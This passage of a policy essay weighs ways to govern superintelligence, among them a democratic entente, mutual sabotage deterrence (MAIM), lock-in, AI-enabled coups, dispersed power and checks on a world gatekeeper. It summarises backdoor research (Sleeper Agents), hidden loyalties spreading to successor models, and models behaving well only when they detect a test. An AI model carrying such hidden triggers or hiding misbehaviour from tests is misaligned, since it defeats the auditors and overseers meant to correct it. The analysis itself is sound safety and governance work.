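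The more forceful methods require the powers of a state, and they leave the world with a gatekeeper that has no charter, no fixed term and no members who could vote against it. Before the gatekeeper's lead became decisive, a government could still stop it with a legal order, as the Anthropic case shows. Afterwards, its rivals, and perhaps the citizens of its own country, would depend on its goodwill.

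### Amodei's "entente" of democracies

A state or an alliance might seek such a lead on purpose. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if temporary. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain.

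Amodei proposed a coalition because he thought autocracies could use powerful AI to conquer their neighbours and control their own people. A coalition would spread power more widely than a single company or country, and its offer would give outsiders a reason to join. But the coalition would set the terms, and would first become strong enough to make refusing them dangerous.

The countries that might form this coalition hold most of the world's computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. The United States thus has about five times as much as China, but the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so this advantage equals only about one year of growth. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, it equals about seven months.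 The estimate is crude because several American companies share those chips and use many of them to serve customers, but it is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone.

The coalition would also have to convince its rival that it would keep its promises. Suppose China's leaders think they have a 20 percent chance of winning the race, and value winning at 100 and losing at 0. An offer they fully trusted would tempt them if it was worth more than 20. If they saw only a 25 percent chance that the coalition would keep its word once dominant, the offer would have to be worth more than 80. Military superiority makes refusal more dangerous, but it also makes the promise harder to trust, since nobody could force the coalition to keep it.

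Tegmark replied in October 2024 with *The Hopium Wars*, which called the strategy a delusion. He argued that nobody knew how to control the AI that such a race would produce, so whoever finished first would lose along with everyone else. He thought the United States and China should each set strict safety standards for their own companies, because an uncontrollable AI built at home would threaten their own security. They could then compete to build useful tools that people could control, including very powerful ones. His argument corresponds to the case in the earlier racing game where both developers think disaster is likely.

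Amodei said that he took the risks seriously, and he wrote the essay to describe how well things could go if people managed them. The disagreement is about how much a race would add to those risks. Suppose that racing raises the coalition's chance of finishing first from 50 to 90 percent, but leaves so little time for safety work that the winner's chance of controlling its AI falls from 80 to 60 percent. The chance that a rival controls a superintelligence then falls from 40 to 6 percent, but the chance that nobody controls the superintelligence rises from 20 to 40 percent. On these numbers, racing makes sense to someone who fears a Chinese victory as much as extinction, but not to someone who thinks extinction is much worse.

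Persuasion's article supports Tegmark's side with a comparison to nuclear weapons. The winner of a nuclear arms race has weapons that do nothing until someone decides to use them, but a superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives, and its makers might be unable to direct it. If so, the coalition would have no reliable weapon to enforce its terms and no benefits to hand out.

### What Amodei's essay on pacing changes

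In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Common Dreams describes as a call for a global slowdown. He wrote that recent events had convinced him that investing in safety was not enough, and warned that commercial competition could become a race to the bottom. The Korea Times lists embedded outside evaluators, capability thresholds and a path to shared standards among his proposals.

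The most obvious change is that Amodei now wants developers to slow down together, whereas the coalition of 2024 was supposed to scale quickly. The two positions can be compatible, because a coalition that is ahead has time to be careful. With a seven-month lead, it could spend three months on extra safety work and still be four months ahead. But it can do this only once, and a slowdown of several years would need China to slow down too.

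A slowdown is harder to arrange if the coalition is still trying to keep China behind. If the countries denying China chips also asked it to slow down, Chinese leaders might reasonably suspect that the request served the same aim. A Korea Times editorial suggests using the slowdown to develop ways of detecting secret projects, assessing dangerous abilities independently and handling incidents together. A slowdown would look less like a trick if both governments got the same information from these measures. The editorial also argues that such a proposal cannot come from a single company.

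Miotti, one of the critics who want a ban, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. That seems too strong, since researchers might use the extra years to solve some safety problems and governments might use them to learn how to inspect one another. But he is right that a slower pace does not settle who, if anyone, should eventually build a superintelligence.

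### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Both the entente and Altman's third endgame assume that rivals will let the leader finish. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that they would not. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a state has cause for alarm if it sees a rival approaching superintelligence, because the rival could either dominate everyone else with the AI or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

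The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert tampering, such as having an insider spoil a training run. It could then move on to cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this position, since each can sabotage the others' projects today. They also advise the United States against a secretive crash programme to build superintelligence first, because China would probably notice the programme and might attack it.

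Under MAIM, each major power stops the others from gaining a decisive lead, so there is no single gatekeeper. All of them may keep building and using AI short of that lead. Yudkowsky's moratorium, like MAIM, relies on the threat to destroy data centres, but its members would obey a common ban and use force mainly against those outside it.

Deterrence works best when everyone knows which act will bring punishment. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for a decisive lead in AI may look like ordinary business until late in the process. *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses on the point at which AI systems do AI research with little or no human involvement and each generation builds a better one. Companies are approaching that point gradually, and it is unclear whether a laboratory crosses the line when AI does a quarter, half or nearly all of its research. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David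 Abecassis of MIRI argued that deterrence would need clearer red lines, set early enough for a state to act in time.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the strategy in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), replying that governments could clarify the lines by talking to each other and that deterrence has often worked despite some ambiguity. It has worked that way for many military threats, but ambiguity matters more here because companies cross small thresholds every few months in normal competition. A government that complained about every crossing would soon lose credibility, but if it waited for a dramatic one, it might act too late.

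A state that wants to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead must also detect the attempt in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warned that governments might miss a breakthrough or mistake harmless work for one. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but not what its chips are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI companies have many employees and imperfect security, so capable intelligence agencies can learn a lot about them. This seems right about the companies of 2025, but a government determined to gain a decisive lead could move the work to a secure site with far fewer people, which spies would find harder to enter.

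A threat to sabotage a rival is convincing only if carrying it out would be worthwhile. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival came to dominate it, an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing this, and retaliation would do the attacker 20 units of harm. Attacking makes sense only if the state thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to succeed otherwise, so the threat is hard to believe while the danger still looks remote. Later, the rival may have used its better AI to secure its own networks. If that reduced the attack's chance of working to 15 percent, attacking would not be worthwhile even if the state was certain to be dominated otherwise. The threat might therefore be believable for only a short time, and nobody would know exactly when.

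A successful attack might also achieve little. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) raises this point among other objections, and contrasts MAIM with the much clearer logic of nuclear deterrence. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but copies of the model and the knowledge of how to train it would probably survive elsewhere. If each attack delayed the project by six months, the attacker would have to keep attacking, and the victim would have more reason to retaliate each time. Defenders of MAIM can reply that it is meant to discourage the attempt, and that even a short delay gives governments time to negotiate.

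Nobody can guarantee that such a conflict between two nuclear powers would stay limited. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that governments agree in advance on which steps count as escalation and build the most sensitive data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions would help more after a strike on a remote training centre than after one on the power grid or on a data centre that hospitals and banks also depend on.

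The United States also has more to lose than China. It has about five times as much computing power, so it has many more valuable targets, and its economy may come to depend more on them. China could therefore gain from an exchange of sabotage in which each side destroyed the same share of the other's data centres, because that would slow the leader and China has no lead to lose. This makes a Chinese threat of sabotage more credible than an American one. It may also be the best argument that MAIM would restrain the country most likely to get far ahead.

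Hendrycks and his co-authors expect fear of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections, since a country that can prove it has not crossed the line is less likely to be attacked by mistake. The standoff might then turn into an agreement much like the treaties discussed earlier. Agreeing on a line has a small precedent. In November 2024, according to The Korea Times, Washington and Beijing agreed that they should not delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. But neither government had to open a military site to prove it was keeping that promise, and a line against self-improving AI would be worth little unless each side could inspect the other's laboratories.

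## How a central authority could entrench itself, and the case for dispersed power

Rivals can restrain one another by threatening sabotage. An authority that controlled them all would have no equal, and if the wrong people captured it, nobody might be strong enough to remove them. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that totalitarians could take over institutions created to stop the misuse of powerful technologies. It doesn't consider a permanent regime particularly likely, because the rulers would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad, though advanced AI could weaken that resistance.

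### What ended past totalitarian regimes

Totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, a forum version of the same profile. The worst periods were fairly short. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet state killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

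The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to end or whether the world was lucky. He thought their main weakness was succession, because a totalitarian state lasts only if each leader hands over to another believer. Free countries make this harder, because to keep up with them the state has to let its future leaders learn from abroad, and what they see there may destroy their faith in the system. If the state isolates them instead, it falls dangerously far behind. In extracts from a draft of the chapter, Caplan (2005) concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

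Caplan's argument assumes that leaders change totalitarian regimes more often than crowds do, and that contact with richer, freer countries weakens belief in the regime. The Soviet Union fits this well, but North Korea fits badly, since one family has ruled it since 1948 even though neighboring South Korea is far richer. Foreign rivals therefore make a lasting tyranny less likely but do not rule it out.

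Caplan guessed a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remained. Nobody can test these figures, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he relies on rival countries to prevent lasting totalitarianism. He feared that people who turned to world government to prevent other catastrophes would bring about a worse one.

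AI could help a ruler with all three problems. Machines could watch for dissent and replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Instead of trusting an heir, a ruler could leave instructions to an AI that would always follow them. A gatekeeper with authority over the whole world would have no foreign rivals to overtake it if its economy stagnated, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare with their own.

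### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. Lock-in means that nobody can change a ruler, an institution or a set of values anymore.

In their account, an institution would begin by storing its goals digitally in many places. The record could be far more detailed than a written constitution, and might even include a working simulation of the founder's brain that the institution could consult about unforeseen situations. AI systems would then carry out the goals. If one of them began to drift, others could compare it with the stored original and reset it. Surviving copies could replace any that a disaster destroyed.

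Copying makes digital records extremely durable. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of containing an error at a given point, and the institution follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time with three copies and about once in 80 million cases with nine. Human succession is much less reliable. If each new leader has a one in five chance of being a reformer, a regime has about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten successions unchanged.

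The argument needs several assumptions:

- People can build AGI.
- The builders can make it pursue the goals they choose.
- The institution starts with enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger.
- No natural disaster or outside civilisation destroys it.

Even if all of these hold, the argument shows only that lock-in is possible, not that anyone will choose it. An institution could also lock in something good, such as a ban on slavery. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century might fix the course of the very long-term future, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

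The assumption that people can choose an AI's goals matters most for a gatekeeper. Many people want a gatekeeper because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend. Until someone does, a would-be dictator cannot rely on a superintelligence either. Solving the problem would reduce the danger of uncontrolled AI but increase the danger of a human ruler with perfectly obedient AI. A gatekeeper would therefore be most worth capturing just as it completed its task, so a plan for dissolving it should be ready before then.

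### How a small group could seize power with AI

Before a tyranny can become permanent, someone must also take power, and coups have usually required many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the state running, and other forces have to stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could reduce the need for human help.

Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Suppose the director of a world gatekeeper wants to misuse its powers, and each person who knows about the plan has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. A plan that needs 1,000 people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If AI does nearly all the work and only 20 people need to know, the chance rises to 82 percent.

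Someone could also give an AI a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the person it served needed it. AI systems that helped train their successors could pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems used by an army or a government. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that part of this is possible. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A trigger of that kind is much simpler than a lasting plan to help one person take power. But if a world gatekeeper used the same AI everywhere, a single hidden loyalty could make it fail everywhere at once.

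The last route is exclusive access to AI that is better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. A company might gain this advantage for a few months during a race, but a shared laboratory with a legal monopoly would have it by design. This is much of why Forethought has doubts about a single Western project.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power could lose it to the AI if it were badly designed, because they would have to trust it with the takeover and could not easily use other humans to control it. If so, preventing human coups would also prevent some AI takeovers.

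Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for companies and national governments, and some would suit a world gatekeeper better than others.

| Safeguard | How well it suits a world gatekeeper |
|---|---|
| Train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully | Well, if someone else decides what is lawful |
| Have outside experts search AI systems for hidden loyalties | Well, and rival member states would be motivated auditors |
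| Secure the models so that no insider can secretly alter them | Well |
| Tell outsiders what the models can do and how leaders use them | Partly, since some details could help people build forbidden systems |
| Share the strongest capabilities among several institutions | Badly, if the gatekeeper's purpose is to restrict them |
| Divide control of military AI, so that nobody commands most of it | Well, if the gatekeeper relies on its members' forces and has none of its own |

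Sharing capabilities is the hardest to adapt. A gatekeeper that builds the most powerful AI must choose between keeping its monopoly and giving others the means to resist it. A gatekeeper that bans such AI for everyone, including itself, avoids this choice, so on this point a halt like the one in MIRI's draft is safer than a shared laboratory.

### When the risk of capture outweighs the protection

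A gatekeeper can be worth having even if someone might capture it, because doing without one is dangerous too. Suppose the world faces a chance h of catastrophe each year without a gatekeeper and a smaller chance r with one. The danger lasts T years, after which people know how to build AI safely. Someone might also capture the gatekeeper permanently, which has a chance q of happening and is as bad as a catastrophe.

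The world comes through safely with probability (1 − h)ᵀ if there is no gatekeeper. With one, it has to avoid both capture and catastrophe, so the probability is (1 − q)(1 − r)ᵀ. The gatekeeper is the better choice only when:

q < 1 − ((1 − h)/(1 − r))ᵀ

A short period of danger does not justify much risk of a permanent tyranny. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 1 percent without a gatekeeper (h) and 0.1 percent with an incorruptible one (r), the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe over 50 years is 61 percent without the gatekeeper and 95 percent with it. The gatekeeper is then worth having if the chance of capture is below about 36 percent. Over 10 years the chances are 90 and 99 percent, so the limit falls to about 9 percent.

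The limit also depends on how bad capture would be. 80,000 Hours thinks a permanent dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse. Others may think life under tyranny is still worth living, or that some later generation might escape. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of capture for the same values of h and r, assuming a captured gatekeeper would still block dangerous AI.

| Years of danger | Capture is half as bad as catastrophe | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
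|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| 50 | 73% | 36% | 18% |
| 100 | Any chance | 60% | 30% |

Capture might also be a yearly risk. If that risk is c, the gatekeeper is better whenever c is below 1 − (1 − h)/(1 − r), however long the danger lasts. With the same numbers, this limit is about 0.9 percent a year. A real gatekeeper would probably face both kinds of risk, since either its founders or later leaders might seize control. With an initial risk of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, the gatekeeper is worth creating only if the danger would last more than about 17 years.

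Most disagreement comes from h, the yearly risk without a gatekeeper. If h is 0.2 percent, the highest acceptable chance of capture over 50 years falls from 36 percent to 5 percent. If h is 5 percent, it rises to 92 percent. Two people could therefore agree about how easily institutions are captured and still disagree about whether to build a gatekeeper.

The formula also leaves out the tyranny that might arise without a gatekeeper, for example if one company or state won the race. Only the risk of tyranny that a gatekeeper adds counts against it, so if there were a 10 percent chance of tyranny without one, the limit over 10 years would rise from 9 percent to about 18 percent.

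A weaker gatekeeper may be the best choice. Suppose a strong gatekeeper cuts the yearly risk of disaster to 0.1 percent but has a 20 percent chance of capture, while a weaker one cuts the risk only to 0.4 percent but has a 5 percent chance of capture. Over 10 years, the world has a 91 percent chance of avoiding both disaster and capture with the weaker gatekeeper. With the strong one it has a 79 percent chance, which is worse than with no gatekeeper. Over 50 years, the chances are 78 percent with the weaker one and 76 percent with the strong one. The strong gatekeeper does better only if the danger lasts even longer.

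### The case for dispersed power

Supporters of dispersed power would rather lower h directly, by making society harder to damage. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his programme "d/acc", which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that technology should advance quickly, but that people should favour the kinds that help them defend themselves over the kinds that help them do harm.

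The fields range from secure software and protection against disease to better ways for the public to judge what is true. *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) adds decentralised AI and physical resilience, meaning the ability of towns and infrastructure to keep working after an attack. These tools also have a political purpose, because frightened people look for a powerful protector where attack is easy. In a 2023 essay, Buterin gave the opposite example of Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend and helped it stay decentralised. If filters, vaccines and secure computers made everyone easier to defend, people would have less need of a gatekeeper.

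Weak defences can also work in combination. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. Filtering indoor air halves the number to 1.5, and quick, cheap tests cut it by another 40 percent to 0.9. Since each case leads to less than one new case on average, the outbreak dies out without anyone gaining the power to arrest people. The same filters and tests would protect people from natural diseases, so the money would not be wasted if no attack ever came.

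Buterin's essay also reported a series of informal Twitter polls. In each, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly on it, whether held by a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not typical of people in general, but the results show that some people who like new technology fear a monopoly more than a delay.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. In their view, a system's ability to do harm depends on the power people give it, so society will have many chances to keep control. They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, with resilience, which prepares society to limit the damage and recover, whoever has the technology.

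They object to nonproliferation partly because they expect it to fail as knowledge spreads and models become cheaper to build, a problem that MIRI's limits also face. Worse, they argue, the policy makes its own failure more dangerous. If everyone relies on a few approved models, one flaw can affect the whole economy at once. A forbidden model that escapes would also reach a society that has neglected its defences because it expected the ban to hold.

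Some advocates of dispersed power prefer defences close to the point of harm. An AI asked to write a marketing email often cannot tell whether the sender means to deceive someone, so training it to refuse is unreliable. An email service can scan for fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. Defenders can also use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. Other useful measures include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping the market competitive.

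These policies help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary. A world gatekeeper is a much bigger gamble. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would worsen AI's real problems by concentrating wealth and power. The mistake would be hard to undo, because the gatekeeper could claim that its vigilance was the reason nothing had gone wrong.

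Dispersed power also makes mistakes easier to notice and escape. Countries that try different policies can learn from one another, and people can move away from bad governments. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere. It adds that voters already know too little about what national governments do and would find a world government even harder to oversee. Its case is cosmopolitan in that it opposes a world government but welcomes trade and migration across borders.

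### If attack is much cheaper than defence

Dispersal fails if an attack that takes few resources can destroy more than anyone has the resources to protect. If each person with an engineered disease infected 12 others, the clean air and quick tests that stopped the earlier outbreak would reduce that number only to 3.6, and the disease would keep spreading. Defenders would need several more measures of the same strength in place everywhere before the attack.

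In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, inexpensive method by which a small group with ordinary education and resources could do catastrophic damage to humanity. The order of inventions matters because the harm a technology does depends on what else exists at the time. A missile shield might keep the peace if it came before the missiles, which is a good reason to develop defences sooner.

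But some recipes might be "dominant", or extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings. Nielsen's clearest example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which people could prevent only by suppressing the research. He considers such a recipe implausible. He takes more seriously a self-replicating machine that is easy to make and hard to stop, because something similar has happened twice, when life began and when early organisms filled the air with oxygen. He thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin under present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. Even an obedient superintelligence could be dangerous, because it could serve a doomsday cult.

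Nielsen admits he is relying on intuition. He notes that physicists and chemists tend to expect hidden dangers in nature, while many economists do not. The possibility of a dominant recipe doesn't by itself justify a gatekeeper, but advocates of dispersal cannot show that defence will always win.

Superintelligence is the hardest case for both sides. If many people have AI of similar strength, those who want peace may be able to contain the few who do not. But if one system improves itself much faster than the rest, everyone else's defences may soon be useless. AI has advanced quickly at hacking and AI research since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025, which is evidence against any plan that needs decades to build defences. It is weaker evidence against their claim that institutions adopt technology slowly, because an AI may be able to do a job long before anyone trusts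 it to. However, attackers can use a new AI system against a hospital before the hospital approves that system for its own use.

Besides defence, Buterin is open to a temporary form of gatekeeping. Coinlive's summary of his 2025 post lists two strategies for AI safety: legal liability for those who build, supply or use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" in industrial computer hardware. He would use the pause only if liability seemed too weak. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two to give people time to prepare at a critical moment.

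Power also does not stay dispersed on its own. Companies merge, and a leader in AI may pull further ahead every month. To keep power dispersed, somebody has to enforce competition laws, keep chip supplies open and stop a state from conquering its neighbours. The realistic alternative to a world gatekeeper is therefore a group of governments strong enough to check one another, and they may still have to agree on a few bans.

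### Checks on a gatekeeper and who would enforce them

A promise that limits a gatekeeper works only if someone outside the gatekeeper can notice a violation and act on it. A singleton in Bostrom's sense would have no such outsiders, because it could defeat any threat to its supremacy. The checks below can therefore protect people only from a gatekeeper that remains weaker than its members combined.

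**Narrow mandates.** A charter could let the gatekeeper block dangerous training runs and do nothing else. An independent court could rule on whether it had exceeded this power, but member governments would have to enforce the ruling. Enforcement would be easier if the gatekeeper also lacked the equipment to do more. An agency that can count chips but has no police cannot do much to a journalist, whereas a tyrant could repurpose the cameras that a high-tech panopticon uses for public safety. However, a narrow agency may miss a new danger, and each emergency will be an argument for widening its powers.

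**Expiry dates.** For about three centuries, Roman dictators gave up their office within six months. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Both commanded armies that were loyal to them rather than to the state. The AI Nanny's 200-year limit has the same weakness, because the Nanny would command a machine workforce. An expiry date is more credible if the power ends unless others act to renew it. For example, members could supply the gatekeeper's money and inspectors for only two years at a time. They could then enforce the limit by declining to renew this support, as long as the gatekeeper could not run without it.

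Aguirre's plan to require signatures from several authorities for chips could extend to any important action by a gatekeeper. Suppose any three of five keyholders can act together, and each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 percent. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that a single threat or hidden software flaw compromises all five, the total rises to about 6 percent. The keyholders should therefore come from countries with different interests and use different technology. Requiring all five to agree would make abuse harder, but any one keyholder could then block action in an emergency.

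Buterin's soft pause splits the keys and also makes them less worth stealing. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not stop a rival's computers without stopping their own. The three bodies would check one another, and the chips would enforce the signature requirement automatically. But a state that learned to bypass the lock could keep its own computers running while everyone else's stopped, so the plan needs hardware that can resist governments, which may not exist yet.

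**Rotating control.** Members could change the director every few years and move important facilities between countries. Each director would have less time to build a personal following and a reason to expose the previous director's abuses. The members would have to enforce each handover, perhaps by refusing to obey a director whose term had ended. Rotation also gives more people a chance to seize power. If each of ten directors has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. If most of the staff are AI systems, replacing the director achieves little unless inspectors also check whom those systems obey.

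Outside experts could audit the gatekeeper's models, orders and computer use, but they would have little independence if the gatekeeper could dismiss them. To find a hidden loyalty, they would need the training data and records as well as the finished model, since a model can behave well whenever it detects a test. Full publication could help someone build a forbidden system, so auditors from rival states may have to work in secret and publish only their conclusions. Their governments would then have to act on the findings.

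**A right to leave.** As under the Benevolent Dictator, nobody could escape a ban on dangerous AI by moving. A state could have a legal right to withdraw, but it would need to be strong enough to use that right, and the other members would fear that it was leaving to build the forbidden system. A partial right is more practical. A country might leave the organisation, stop funding it and reject its other rules, but still let another body that both sides trust inspect its largest data centres. The remaining members would have to respect that choice, which is more likely if several of them might one day want to leave too.
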